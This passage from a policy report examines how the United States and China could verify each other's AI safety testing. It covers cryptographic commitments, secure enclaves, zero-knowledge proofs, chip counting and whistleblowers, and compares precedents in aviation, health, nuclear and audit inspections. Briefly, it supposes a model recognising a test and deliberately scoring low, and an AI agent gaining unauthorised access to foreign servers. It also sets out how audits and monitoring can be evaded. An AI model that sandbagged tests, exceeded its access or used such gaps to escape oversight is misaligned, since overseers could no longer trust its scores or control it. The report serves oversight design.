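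A secret threshold is harder to game but easier to change once the score is known. The body can prevent such a change by publishing a cryptographic commitment to the number before testing, then revealing it after the year's tests are over. Harack and colleagues describe a similar escrow for sensitive declarations, in which the delay before disclosure can shrink as trust grows. They warn that a false declaration could go unnoticed for a long time, so the other side should be able to demand some of the contents at random.

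Developers could fairly object to a secret threshold. They need to know roughly what they must prevent, and they may spend a lot on a model before learning that it failed. The body could publish what the threshold means, for example that the model helps a novice about as much as a trained biologist would, and keep the exact score secret until later. It would then have to change the score occasionally, because developers would remember the old one.

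### Must both countries disclose the same things?

Most leading American models are closed, according to AP, while China promotes wide use of its open ones. American testers can therefore measure more of China's models without asking permission than Chinese testers can of America's. *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) cites an evaluation that found Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 refused requests for help with bioweapons less reliably than American models.

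A Chinese negotiator could reasonably say that Chinese companies have already published the most sensitive item, their model weights, and that the United States should now provide something in return. An American could answer that published weights reveal very little about China's system for detecting dangerous AI. They don't show whether anyone tested the model before release, or what the authorities would have done about a bad result. According to the Korea Times, Concordia AI found that only five of ten leading Chinese developers had published safety evaluation results alongside any release over the previous year.

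Both arguments seem right to me.

For a closed American model, China would mostly lack evidence about the model itself, which the United States could supply through an auditor's results or supervised tests. If the model were Chinese and open, the United States would mostly lack evidence of whether Chinese authorities had tested it, when, and what they concluded. If both countries disclosed the same documents, one government would therefore know more than the other. A fairer rule would have each country supply whatever evidence the other lacks, so that both answer the same questions with similar confidence.

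The timing of the evidence should also differ between closed and open models. A developer can restrict a closed model or add safeguards after a problem appears, so records of monitoring after release are valuable. For open models, proof of testing before release matters more, because nobody can recall a model once people have copied it.

These duties should depend on whether a model is open or closed, not on which country it comes from. MacCarthy writes that China is moving toward keeping its most capable models closed and limiting them to approved users. AP reports that the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, wants the United States to develop more open models. An agreement that assumed Chinese models were open and American models were closed could be out of date within a year or two.

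The two governments also differ in what they can disclose. Chinese regulators can inspect the training data and algorithms behind public AI services, as Poe Zhao explains in The Indian Express. CAISI has only what companies agree to give it, so the United States might promise a file it has no power to obtain. It would need new legal powers or the companies' written consent before signing an agreement.

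Strategic interests also make equal disclosure harder. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* proposes developing verification technology for countries that distrust each other, and also extending the American lead over China. A Chinese official could suspect that the verification technology is meant to serve that lead, even though an American reader may find the two aims compatible. According to The Korea Times, a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster has already warned that safety talks could become another attempt to contain the country's technological rise.

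Countries would find it easier to start with a modest exchange. Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, favours "AI safety in parallel", with limited sharing about threats and ways to detect dangerous capabilities. Such sharing could cover the public rows of the sheet and perhaps some of the yearly totals.

Incident reports may be the best place to try requiring exactly the same disclosures from each country. Paul Triolo, a China technology specialist, says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that a report would likely be triggered if, for example, an autonomous agent gained unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in the US or China. Both governments would first have to make their major AI companies report serious incidents at home, then agree on when to notify each other.

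When an AI agent breaks into a server in another country, the victim's country often has logs of the attack already, so a report about it gives away less than a report on an unreleased model. Investigators there can also check the report against their logs. If an American AI agent broke into a Chinese server on 3 March and the American report gave the date as 20 March, Chinese investigators could see the mistake without access to any American test files.

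## Can technical tools prove a claim without revealing secrets?

Cryptography and protected hardware could reduce how much a foreign government has to rely on the auditor. Suppose an American testing body claims that a company's closed model took a test of 100 biology tasks before release and scored below the threshold of 60. A Chinese official wants to check the claim, but neither the company nor the testing body will show the official the model's weights or the test questions.

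### Fixing the test and the threshold in advance

The testing body first puts T and K through a hash function, which turns any file into a short code. Changing one comma in a question changes the code, and nobody knows a practical way to build a second file with the same code. The body keeps T and K secret and publishes the codes, which are the cryptographic commitment.

The body has to attach a long random number to K before hashing it. Otherwise, since K is a whole number from 0 to 100, anyone could hash all 101 possibilities and see which one matched.

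The commitment proves that T and K existed when the body published the codes and that nobody has changed them since. The official still has to trust the date, which is easier if the codes go into a public log that several parties copy. The body could cheat by publishing separate commitments to 60, 70 and 80 and later opening whichever one suits the score. The rules should therefore allow only one commitment for each test.

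The company commits to M in the same way, by publishing a code for its weights.

### Loading the model and the test into protected hardware

Some processors can set aside a sealed area, called a secure enclave or trusted execution environment, that even the machine's owner isn't supposed to be able to read. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, built a prototype that uses one for almost exactly this claim.

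In their design, the enclave starts with software that both sides have inspected. The chip hashes that software and signs the hash, which each side compares with the hash of the version it approved. The company then encrypts M, and the testing body encrypts T, so that only this enclave can decrypt them and neither side sees the other's secret.

The signature shows that the approved software is running, if the chip can be trusted. The chip maker built the signing key into the chip. If the maker kept a copy, or a government forced it to hand one over, whoever held the copy could imitate an enclave and collect both M and T. Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, adds that users have to trust the chip's internal software and trust the chip to resist side-channel attacks, which recover secrets from clues such as timing.

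This is a serious problem between the United States and China, because a Chinese official has little reason to trust a signature from an American chip. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on several makers' hardware, so that each party can choose which signature to believe. The testing body might use both an Nvidia chip and a Huawei chip, for example. But M and T would then have to go into both, and a weakness in either chip would be enough to leak them. The American company would therefore take a bigger risk with its weights to give the Chinese official a more believable result.

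### Running the test

Inside the enclave, the test program gives M the questions, grades the answers and totals the scores. The hardware can prove which program ran, but not that the program works correctly, so both sides still have to read it carefully. If a line of code cuts off the second half of every answer before grading, M will get a low score and the signature will still be valid.

The prototype also shows how hardware limits can distort a score. It ran on ordinary processors with little memory, so Schnabl and colleagues had to compress their model, a small version of Meta's Llama 3.1. The compressed model scored 51.4 percent on a general-knowledge test, while the uncompressed one, run on a graphics processor (GPU), scored 58.9 percent. An audit with a danger threshold of 55 percent would have cleared the compressed model even though the full model exceeded the threshold.

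### Signing what ran

The enclave then produces an attestation, a signed statement that links the codes for M, T and the test program to the result. Schnabl and colleagues would post it in a public log. The official can check that the codes match the earlier commitments and that the attestation is dated before the model's release.

"Before release" is easy to check for a public chatbot, because everyone can see when it launched. Establishing when a company first used a model internally is much harder.

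The official also needs to know that the released model is M. In the prototype's design, each reply to a user can carry an attestation containing the model's code. The summary of the *AViD Workshop 2026* calls proving which version is running technically tractable with current methods.

But any change to the weights changes the code, and companies often adjust a model between testing and release. The biology test also needs a version without safeguards. If the safeguards are filters outside the model, the weights stay the same and the codes match, but if the company trained the model to refuse, the codes differ even though nobody has cheated. Schnabl and colleagues solve a simpler version of this problem by having an enclave sign a statement that a compressed model came from a particular original. Doing the same for a model trained from another would take far more computing inside protected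 hardware.

### Releasing only the result

The enclave can compare M's score with K and release only "below" or "not below". Apart from that result and the published codes, the official learns nothing about M.

Nothing so far stops the company from running the test five times and publishing the best result. The prototype's enclaves make this easier because they start blank each time to protect users' data, so they keep no record of earlier runs. The public log could count the runs instead. If the enclave has to log the start of each run before it receives the questions, a start without a result will show that somebody stopped the run or hid the result.

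### Opening the commitment later

After the year's tests, the auditor receives T, K and the random number, recomputes the codes and compares them with the published ones. A match proves that the body has not changed the questions or the threshold since it fixed them at the start. The auditor can then read the questions. Nobody has to open M's weights, because the auditor only compares codes.

The official no longer has to trust the testing body's account of the score, but must trust the chip maker, the people who reviewed the program, and the auditor's judgement of T.

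### Has anyone tried this?

In 2024, staff from Britain's AI Security Institute and Anthropic tried an enclave evaluation with the nonprofit OpenMined, using an Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, on Microsoft's cloud. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues describe the trial in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*. GPT-2, an old public model, stood in for Anthropic's secret model, and five rows of a public biology dataset stood in for the institute's secret test.

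The process took 28 minutes with everybody on a call. The computation took 71 seconds, and people spent the rest of the time agreeing on what to run. Participants found the technical detail heavy and wanted something as simple as the padlock in a web browser. Simplicity matters for a diplomatic tool because few ministers will read an attestation themselves.

OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* describes a later trial that used real secrets. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) and then Singapore's national testing body evaluated Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite in GPU enclaves. Google DeepMind couldn't see the evaluators' unreleased prompts, and neither evaluator could see the model's weights.

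This is good evidence that a company and a foreign testing body can work this way. But OpenMined makes the software, and its account doesn't mention a threshold fixed in advance or a public log of runs. The enclaves also ran on Google's cloud, so the evaluators relied on the hardware to hide their prompts from the company they were testing. Singapore and Google are on friendly terms, and a hostile state would try much harder to break into the hardware.

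The American centre has taken a smaller step. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* announces joint research on evaluations that keep the model, the data or the test confidential. The UK government's *Secure AI infrastructure* asks industry for information and invites specialists in confidential computing and verification to respond.

Cost probably won't be the main obstacle. The *Attestable Audits* prototype cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), about 48 times the $0.12 cost on an unprotected GPU. The paper's published figure of 21.7 times is for an ordinary processor without an enclave. Schnabl and colleagues expect GPU enclaves to reduce the overhead to about five times, and Trask and colleagues cite a slowdown of less than 5 percent for the GPU enclave itself.

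### Proof without trusting the chip

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a computation was correct without revealing its secret inputs. It relies on mathematics, so the official doesn't have to trust a chip maker.

Such proofs work because checking a calculation can be much easier than doing it. Most of a language model's computation consists of multiplying large tables of numbers. Multiplying two tables with a thousand rows and a thousand columns takes a billion small multiplications. To check a claim that tables A and B multiply to give C, the checker can pick a random column of numbers r and compare A(Br) with Cr, which takes only about three million multiplications. If any entry in C is wrong, the two results will almost certainly differ.

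Proof systems for AI models extend this idea to the whole run. The company commits to the numbers before seeing the random challenge, so it can't adjust them afterward. It also adds random masks so that its answers don't reveal the weights. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) proposed packaging such proofs into a certificate of test results for a model whose weights stay secret.

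Until recently, this was too slow to be practical for large models. An older system called VerInf took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens from Llama 4 Maverick, a Meta model with 400 billion parameters, according to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026). In November 2026, Anthropic released FlashProve, which handles about 110 tokens per second with the same model on one H100 GPU, or 1,000 tokens in about nine seconds.

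Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that FlashProve takes about 72 times the GPU time of ordinary use, and about 94 times at the heaviest load tested. The proof for a 1,024-token request is about 19 megabytes, and an ordinary computer can check it in about 17 seconds.

That would take too much computing power for every chatbot conversation, but it is practical for a short test. If each of the 100 biology tasks were a multiple-choice question of 1,024 tokens, one GPU could produce all the proofs in about 15 minutes. Checking them would take about half an hour.

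Most tests for dangerous capabilities require longer answers than a multiple-choice quiz. FlashProve can handle only 1,024 tokens at a time, and an agent trying to break into a network may produce many thousands. By default, each proof covers a single token (Solberg 2026, *Sable*). That is enough for an answer of "B", but not for a page of laboratory instructions. FlashProve can also check every token of a longer reply, but against a looser standard.

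FlashProve hides the model's weights but not the questions, because the checker needs both the question and the reply. The Chinese official would therefore have to see the questions in T or let an auditor do the checking.

The proof also covers a modified copy of the model that uses only whole numbers and always picks the most likely next token. Solberg reports that the copy's choice differed from the 16-bit model's at 6.8 percent of positions in one set of texts and 9.4 percent in another. Song, an independent researcher, objects that such a proof concerns a substitute rather than the model customers use. The objection is fair, but a testing body could accept the copy if it first showed that both versions scored about the same on T.

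There are alternatives, but each gives something up:

- Solberg's own system, Sable, covers a whole reply, including any random choices. It proved 4,096 tokens from a 32-billion-parameter model in 92.5 seconds, at a cost of about six cents. But it isn't zero-knowledge, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would leak a closed model's weights.
- Song's system checks random samples of the computation as the model really runs. At its default setting, a company could replace just under half of the tokens in every reply and still pass. That may be tolerable for a customer who suspects a cheaper model, but half a reply is more than enough room to hide a dangerous answer. Lowering the limit to 10 percent makes a proof about 6.6 times as expensive.
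- *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) also relies on sampling. The company commits to every intermediate number and then reveals a few along a path through the model. The commitment takes 5.8 milliseconds, against 388 seconds for a full proof of a 7-billion-parameter model with an older system, but each check exposes some of the weights.

Zero-knowledge proofs remove the need to trust the chip maker but add software that somebody has to review. Anthropic has machine-checked mathematics for FlashProve's protocol, but it doesn't promise that its paper, formal protocol and running code match, according to Help Net Security. For the next few years, enclaves look more practical for long agent tests, and zero-knowledge proofs could be useful for short tests where neither side trusts the other's chips.

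### The six layers

The enclave is one part of a larger scheme. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, July 2025) describes six largely independent ways to check whether a country follows rules on large-scale AI. It was published as a working paper, before formal peer review.

| Layer | How it works | Use in auditing a detection system | Maturity and remaining work |
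|---|---|---|---|
| **Security features in chips** | The chip runs only approved software and signs a record of its work | Shows which model took the test and which one is in use | Early versions exist; needs designs that outsiders can check, stronger protection against tampering, and adoption by chip makers |
| **Network taps** | Devices that both sides have vetted copy the traffic between chips and compare it with the declared work | Could expose an undeclared training run in a known data centre | Not ready; needs suitable taps, software to analyse the traffic, and small computing clusters that both sides trust |
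| **Analog sensors** | Meters record power use and similar signals, while trusted computers rerun samples of the declared work | Checks whether the declared work accounts for all the chips' activity | Not ready; needs sensors, tamper-proof enclosures, better predictions of power use, and ways to spot data designed to fool the rerun |
| **Whistleblower programmes** | Staff report violations through a protected channel | Can reveal skipped tests, softened findings and hidden models | Usable soon; effectiveness depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
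| **Interviews** | Inspectors question staff and compare their answers | Can show that the files and the staff's accounts disagree | Usable soon; effectiveness depends on how well people lie |
| **National intelligence** | Agencies use informants, intercepted communications and hacking | Can find undeclared models and data centres | Already in use; adversarial, and hard for a third party to check |

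Baker and colleagues found a plausible answer to every obstacle they identified, but much of the technology has not been built. They expect states to be able to get around the chip features, taps and sensors until research makes substantial progress. They call for funding, pilot programmes and teams that try to break the designs.

The Gemini trial and FlashProve have since advanced the technology, but neither shows that a chip can withstand attack by a determined state. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, offers a first overall design for a verification system in *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*. Critics can look for flaws in the design on paper before anyone tries to break it in a laboratory.

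The chip features matter most for the claim about M. The taps and sensors are meant for activities that use thousands of chips for months, but a biology test might need only a few chips for an afternoon. The taps and sensors become important when the question is whether a country has other models.

None of the three hardware layers can show what people did with a bad result. A chip can sign that M scored 63, but it can't show whether the director told the minister or whether the minister ignored the warning. Only records and people can reveal a failure like OpenAI's response to the 27 June alert. An auditor of a detection system therefore needs the personnel layers even if the hardware becomes excellent.

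### The undeclared model

A perfect proof about M is no evidence about a second model, M2, that the company never declared.

*Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Anthropic declined to let Britain's AI Security Institute test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release. The article attributes this to people who spoke to the Financial Times, which is how the public learned that the institute had not tested the model. If the institute had held flawless proofs for every earlier Claude model, those proofs would all have stayed valid, and Mythos 5.1 would still have gone untested.

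This is the completeness problem. The company can prove that M took a test with one good record, but to prove that there is no M2, it has to account for every place where M2 could be. Baker and colleagues split the task into checking that known data centres did only the declared work and checking that there are no unknown ones.

They also point out that a government that wants to cheat will choose the weakest check. If inspectors would catch 99 percent of false declarations but only 30 percent of hidden data centres, it will build a hidden data centre, and the whole system's detection rate will be about 30 percent. Spending more on better proofs about M would then achieve very little.

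#### Counting chips

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, recommend tracking chips from the factory instead of searching for secret data centres. Only a few companies make advanced chips, whereas data centres can be hard to find and a developer may be able to spread one training run over several of them. Inspectors could start by visiting known sites, counting the chips and installing cameras. Chips that report their location would be less intrusive, but somebody who extracted a chip's secret key could fake its location.

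The count has to be very accurate. In the earlier example, a country can account for 970,000 of its million chips. If each of the other 30,000 does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, roughly what an H100 achieves in training, together they would reach the claim's limit of 10²⁶ operations in about 96 days. For a secret run of that size to take more than a year, the country would have to account for over 99.2 percent of its chips.

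Chip accounting also works badly if M2 is a modified copy of M, since a company could give M extra training on virology with far fewer chips than it used to build M. Baker and colleagues limit their scheme to large-scale computing, partly because watching small clusters would mean intruding on many more people.

#### Measuring power

Power meters can show that a supposedly idle data centre is busy, but they are much worse at showing what it is doing. Scher and Thiergart think it would probably be difficult to tell types of work apart by power use when a state is trying to disguise the work, though temporary access to the code would help by giving inspectors labelled examples.

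Measurement errors can also hide computing work. A 2 percent error at a site with 100,000 chips could conceal the work of 2,000 chips. Fifteen such sites could conceal the work of 30,000, the same number as before, if the developer can train one model across all the sites.

Scher and Thiergart are more hopeful about limiting the connections between groups of chips. A group of 128 chips could have fast links inside it and a very slow link to the outside. It could still answer users' questions, because text is small, but it couldn't efficiently train a big model with other groups, because that requires exchanging much more data. This needs only small changes to existing technology, but inspectors would have to be on site to make sure nobody added a cable.

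#### Asking people

Interviews need little new technology and can cover hidden models of any size. Inspectors could ask engineers separately what they worked on in March and compare the answers with the computing records. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) suggests that an official from the researcher's own country could oversee the interview to prevent misconduct. The official's presence could also frighten the researcher into silence. Scher lists lie detectors as an option but notes that scientists haven't established that polygraphs are reliable for screening.

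A company could also have five or more employees from different divisions sign a statement that it has no undeclared models. Scher proposes similar statements about banned research. Involving several signatories would make a lie harder to organise, and each would have a personal reason to check that the statement was true.

Whistleblowers can report a model that no inspector knew to ask about, but their value depends heavily on how many people know the secret. If each person who knows has an independent 1 percent chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one of n people does is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, or about 87 percent for 200 people but only 18 percent for 20. The real figures could be much lower, because people who work together fear the same boss and police, so their decisions may not be independent.

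Money and protection might encourage more whistleblowers to come forward. Scher would model the payments on the US Securities and Exchange Commission's programme, which gives whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Scher also suggests asylum for whistleblowers and their families. A Chinese engineer would probably need asylum more than money, but the Chinese government would probably see the offer as an invitation to spy.

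#### Which remedy is best?

| Remedy | Best at finding | Likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| **Chip accounting** | Large training runs on known or traceable chips | Smuggled chips; modified copies of existing models |
| **Power monitoring** | Heavy use of a site that its owner calls idle | Hidden work within the margin of error; disguised training |
| **Interviews** | Contradictions between records and staff | Well-rehearsed lies; people the inspectors never meet |
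| **Whistleblowers** | Hidden models of any size, and deliberate cover-ups | Projects with a few loyal staff |

Chip accounting and whistleblowers make the best pair because a large secret project needs many chips and usually many people, and either could expose it independently. Power monitoring mostly supports the chip count, and interviews help investigate discrepancies.

Very small projects will remain hard to detect. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster with the computing power of about eight H100s, and cites research suggesting that developers worked out around half of the new techniques in two well-known models using less computing power than that. A government can therefore show, at best, that it has no large undeclared models.

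### Why no proof can show that T was a good test

These tools prove only one thing about the score, which is that this program, given M and T, produced a number below K. That can be true even if T is a bad test. If T's answer key is wrong, M will score close to zero, but the chip will still sign the score and the zero-knowledge proof will still pass every check. An enclave would also have signed the failures caused by the misnamed file in the third joint testing exercise.

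The proof would establish only that M gave those answers, so it would be equally valid if M had recognised the test and deliberately done badly.

Whether a low score means safety depends on facts outside the computer, such as what a novice with M could do in a real laboratory. Biologists have to judge that, aided by experiments with human participants. Baker and colleagues treat choosing good rules as a separate, unsolved problem. Scher and Thiergart warn that many important properties of AI systems may remain impossible to verify even if engineers solve the security problems.

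The same hardware can at least help expose a broken test. The testing body could run T on a second model that biologists have already found to be of real help with dangerous work, and publish both signed results. If that model scores 85 and M scores 40, the answer key probably works. If both score 40, T can't tell a dangerous model from a safe one, and the proof about M is not evidence that M is safe.

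## What have audits of national safety systems achieved in other fields?

Outsiders examine governments' oversight of aviation, public health and nuclear energy, and since 2022 American inspectors have been reading the files of accounting firms in China. These audits have pushed governments to fix gaps and to open records they used to withhold. They have been much worse at predicting which country will notice a new danger, or at finding what a government tries to hide.

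### Aviation: grading the regulator

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, sets safety standards for civil aviation and audits how well governments enforce them. By January 2025, it had audited 187 states, which together oversee 99 percent of international air traffic.

ICAO's auditors examine the national aviation authority rather than airlines or aircraft, using a standard list of questions about eight elements of oversight. Five elements concern what a state has set up, such as laws, a regulator and qualified inspectors. The other three concern what the regulator does in practice, including issuing licences, checking the licence holders and getting faults fixed, so a country with excellent laws will still lose marks if it doesn't enforce them.

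Each state signs a memorandum requiring it to answer ICAO's requests for information. If it answers late or vaguely, ICAO can record a finding for that alone. CAISI has no such power over American AI developers, and no foreign auditor has it over CAISI.

A state's score is the share of applicable questions on which ICAO finds it satisfactory. Each question counts equally, so a state that fails 20 of 400 scores 95 percent, whether those 20 concern missing forms or inspectors who can't do their jobs. ICAO therefore handles the worst failures separately. If a state lets an airline keep flying without meeting the minimum requirements, and this creates an immediate risk, ICAO declares a "significant safety concern" and gives every member state the full technical details. The public gets less detail, but anyone can use ICAO's *Safety Audit Results* to compare countries' scores in each category.

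ICAO can't ground an aircraft, so most of the pressure to fix safety problems comes from other governments. In 2015 ICAO declared a significant safety concern about how Thailand certified its airlines. Japan and South Korea blocked new flights by Thai carriers, and the United States downgraded Thailand's safety rating. Thailand set up a new regulator and re-examined its airlines, and ICAO lifted the concern in October 2017.

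An ordinary weak result leads to a list of corrections and often a return visit. Nigeria scored 70 percent in one audit and had 60 to 90 days to fix the shortcomings, according to Aviation Metric's *Nigeria’s NCAA fails ICAO audit, gets 70%*. South Africa's score rose from 91.23 percent in 2023 to a preliminary 95.12 percent after a follow-up mission in April 2026, according to the law firm Deneys.

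But a regulator in a country with a good score can still miss an unfamiliar danger. The United States scored well above the world average, yet its aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), certified the Boeing 737 MAX without properly understanding a new piece of flight-control software. That software contributed to two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, which killed 346 people.

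The review that followed is a useful precedent for AI. The FAA set up a panel to examine how it had certified the aircraft's flight controls, and invited nine foreign aviation authorities to join, including China's. The panel published its report in October 2019 and found that the FAA had known too little about the software to assess it independently. Chinese officials therefore took part in a published review of how an American regulator had missed a danger. The United States had strong reasons to include foreign regulators, since other countries had grounded the aircraft and could decide for themselves when to let it fly again.

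### Health: good scores and a pandemic

The World Health Organization (WHO) has offered Joint External Evaluations since 2016, which grade a country's capacity to prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks. WHO introduced them after the Ebola epidemic in West Africa, when it had become clear that countries' reports on their own readiness were unreliable.

In WHO's Joint External Evaluation, a country first grades itself. A team of experts from other countries and international organisations then visits for about a week, questions officials, tours sites such as laboratories, and agrees on the final scores with its hosts. The third edition has 56 indicators, each scored from 1 (no capacity) to 5 (capacity the country can sustain). WHO publishes the report. A low score brings no penalty, but WHO encourages the country to write a plan to fix the problems, and donors can see where money would help.

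More than 100 countries have volunteered to be evaluated, probably in large part because the format is friendly. That format also makes the scores more lenient, because the host countries have a say in them.

COVID-19 then tested these systems. Haider and colleagues (2020), in the journal Epidemiology & Infection, checked whether countries with higher scores had found their first case sooner. The scores had minimal predictive value, while the risk that a traveller would bring the virus from China explained about two-thirds of the variation in timing. The scores didn't significantly predict deaths either, but the share of people aged 65 and over did.

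A larger study of 177 countries and territories, by the COVID-19 National Preparedness Collaborators in The Lancet (2022), found no meaningful link between preparedness scores and either infection rates or death rates among the infected. Trust in government and in other people predicted low infection rates better than the scores did.

This evidence is less damning than it looks, because deaths depend on a lot besides detection, and countries that test very little record fewer deaths. Ledesma and colleagues (2023), in BMJ Global Health, used age-adjusted estimates of excess deaths and found that better-prepared countries had lower mortality, although they used a different measure of preparedness, the Global Health Security Index.

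A capable system can still fail. The United States scored highly in its 2016 evaluation, but in February 2020 its disease-control agency sent out faulty test kits, which held up testing for weeks. The evaluators could see that the country had excellent laboratories, but not how the agency would handle a new test in a hurry.

Some public-health specialists now also time real outbreaks. Their "7-1-7" target gives a country seven days to detect an outbreak, one day to notify the authorities and seven more to complete the first steps of a response. Bochner and colleagues (2023), in The Lancet Global Health, reviewed 41 events in five countries and found that 27 percent met all three limits. An auditor could time AI incidents in the same way. OpenAI took nine days to connect the Hugging Face attack to its own agents, two days longer than the 7-1-7 target allows for detecting an outbreak.

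### Nuclear material: correct books, missing sites

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons. Countries that joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons must accept IAEA inspections. Each must also run a national accounting system that records the country's nuclear material and reports every change to the agency.

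The inspectors then check the state's books against the material itself. They count and weigh containers, take samples, and leave seals and cameras behind to show whether anyone has moved anything. The basic calculation is

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock.

If a plant starts the year with 500 kilograms of plutonium, receives 200 and ships 150, it should have 550 left. If the inspectors measure 548, they need an explanation for the missing 2 kilograms.

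Measurement error limits what accounting for nuclear material can show. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly the amount at which it can't rule out that someone could build a bomb. At a plant that handles 8,000 kilograms a year, a 1 percent error is 80 kilograms, or ten times that amount. This is one reason inspectors also rely on seals and cameras.

The agency publishes general conclusions every year but keeps most of the detail about individual countries confidential. If it finds that a country has broken its agreement, its governing board can report the country to the UN Security Council.

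In 1992 this method exposed a false declaration by North Korea. The government said that it had separated a small amount of plutonium on one occasion, but the inspectors' samples indicated that it had done so several times. The IAEA asked to see two undeclared sites that it suspected of holding nuclear waste, but it couldn't make North Korea open them. North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the treaty.

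Inspections in Iraq revealed a more basic weakness, which was again the completeness problem. Inspectors visited the country regularly during the 1980s and correctly found its declared material in order. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors with much wider powers found a large secret programme to enrich uranium. Some of the work had gone on at Tuwaitha, the research centre where the earlier inspectors had been checking declared material.

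In 1997 the IAEA responded with the Additional Protocol, an agreement that countries can choose to adopt. Those that do declare much more, including related research and the manufacture of certain equipment. Inspectors can visit more places at short notice and take swabs that detect tiny traces of nuclear material.

The agency also words its conclusions to match its access. If it has only the older kind of agreement with a country, it concludes that the declared material remained in peaceful use. It extends that conclusion to all the country's nuclear material only if the Additional Protocol is in force and the agency has found no sign of undeclared activity. An AI auditor could easily limit its conclusions in the same way.

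Outside tips still matter to nuclear inspectors. An Iranian opposition group publicly revealed the enrichment site at Natanz in August 2002, and the IAEA first visited it the following February. Iran hadn't adopted the Additional Protocol at the time.

Neither the United States nor China has gone through the full version of this audit. The treaty recognises both as nuclear-weapon states, so they accept inspections only at civilian facilities they choose to offer. The IAEA's methods are therefore a good model for an AI agreement between them, but its record is a poor guide to what the two governments will accept.

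### American inspectors, Chinese accounts

The closest precedent between the United States and China concerns company accounts. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects the firms that audit companies listed on American stock exchanges. It works in more than 50 jurisdictions, but China obstructed it for more than a decade.

The main legal obstacle was secrecy. An audit firm's working papers contain the evidence behind its opinion on a company's accounts, and at a state-owned oil company or a telecoms company some of that evidence might count as a state secret. Chinese rules required audit firms to keep the papers in China. A revised securities law that took effect in 2020 also barred audit firms from giving such material to foreign regulators without official permission.

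Congress pressed China to allow full inspections by passing the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act in 2020. The United States would ban trading in the affected companies' shares if Chinese authorities obstructed inspections for three years in a row, which Congress later shortened to two. According to the SEC's *PCAOB Agreement with China on Audit Inspections and Investigations*, the ban threatened roughly 200 companies with a combined market value of $1 trillion to $2 trillion.

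#### The 2022 agreement

The two sides signed an agreement on 26 August 2022. The PCAOB's *FACT SHEET* (2022) on the signing lists three conditions for complete access:

- The PCAOB alone chooses which firms, audits and possible violations to examine, without consulting the Chinese authorities.
- Its inspectors see the complete working papers and can keep the information they need.
- They can interview and take testimony from everyone involved in the audits.

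China's securities regulator described the agreement differently, saying the two sides would communicate and coordinate in advance. CFO Brew's *The US and China say they've reached agreement on audits* (2022) reports this statement and takes it to suggest that Chinese officials would oversee the investigations. The two descriptions of the agreement may both have been compatible with its text, so the PCAOB had to try using its new rights to find out what they allowed in practice.

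The PCAOB sent more than 30 staff to Hong Kong for nine weeks, according to its *FACT SHEET* (2022) from December. They looked at eight audits by two firms, KPMG Huazhen in mainland China and PwC in Hong Kong. They deliberately chose the kinds of audit that China had previously refused to open, including those of large state-owned companies. They also added audits after work began, one of them because of something a firm disclosed on the first day.

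The inspectors asked for two large transfers of documents, one halfway through and one at the end, to see whether China would meet the deadlines, and it did. The PCAOB says it received everything it asked for, without redactions, and spoke to every witness it wanted. In December 2022 it withdrew its finding that China was obstructing inspections.

That was a well-designed test of access, because an inspector who asked only for easy files would have learned very little. The firms learned of their selection between the August signing and the start of fieldwork, so the inspection wasn't a surprise.

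#### Results

*PCAOB Inspections Find Deficiencies in China and Hong Kong Audits* (Steinhardt, 2023) reports that inspectors found serious deficiencies in all four audits they examined at KPMG Huazhen and in three of four at PwC Hong Kong. According to the PCAOB, such a deficiency means the auditor hadn't gathered enough suitable evidence to support its opinion. The company's accounts could still have been accurate.

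Seven out of eight is a poor result, but the inspectors had looked for complicated and risky audits, so it can't be a fair estimate for Chinese audits in general. Erica Williams, then the PCAOB's chair, said the results were in line with other first-time inspections around the world, according to CPA Practice Advisor (2023).

In November 2023 the PCAOB announced sanctions against three China-based firms and four individuals, with fines totalling $7.9 million, according to its *All International Updates*. It later revoked the registration of a small Hong Kong firm over its work for three companies, including Luckin Coffee, a Chinese chain that had invented sales, according to Bloomberg Tax's *US Audit Board Chair Presses China Inspection Access on Last Day* and the American regulators' earlier case against the company. The PCAOB also continued to issue inspection reports, including two in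 December 2025 on Da Hua, a mainland firm, and BDO in Hong Kong.

Some American officials still have doubts. In February 2026 the SEC's chair, Paul Atkins, told senators that new PCAOB members would look into whether competent auditors had robust access to Chinese companies. *US SEC’s Atkins says PCAOB members to review China compliance* (Roland, 2026) describes this as a response to suspicions that China may be gaming the agreement.

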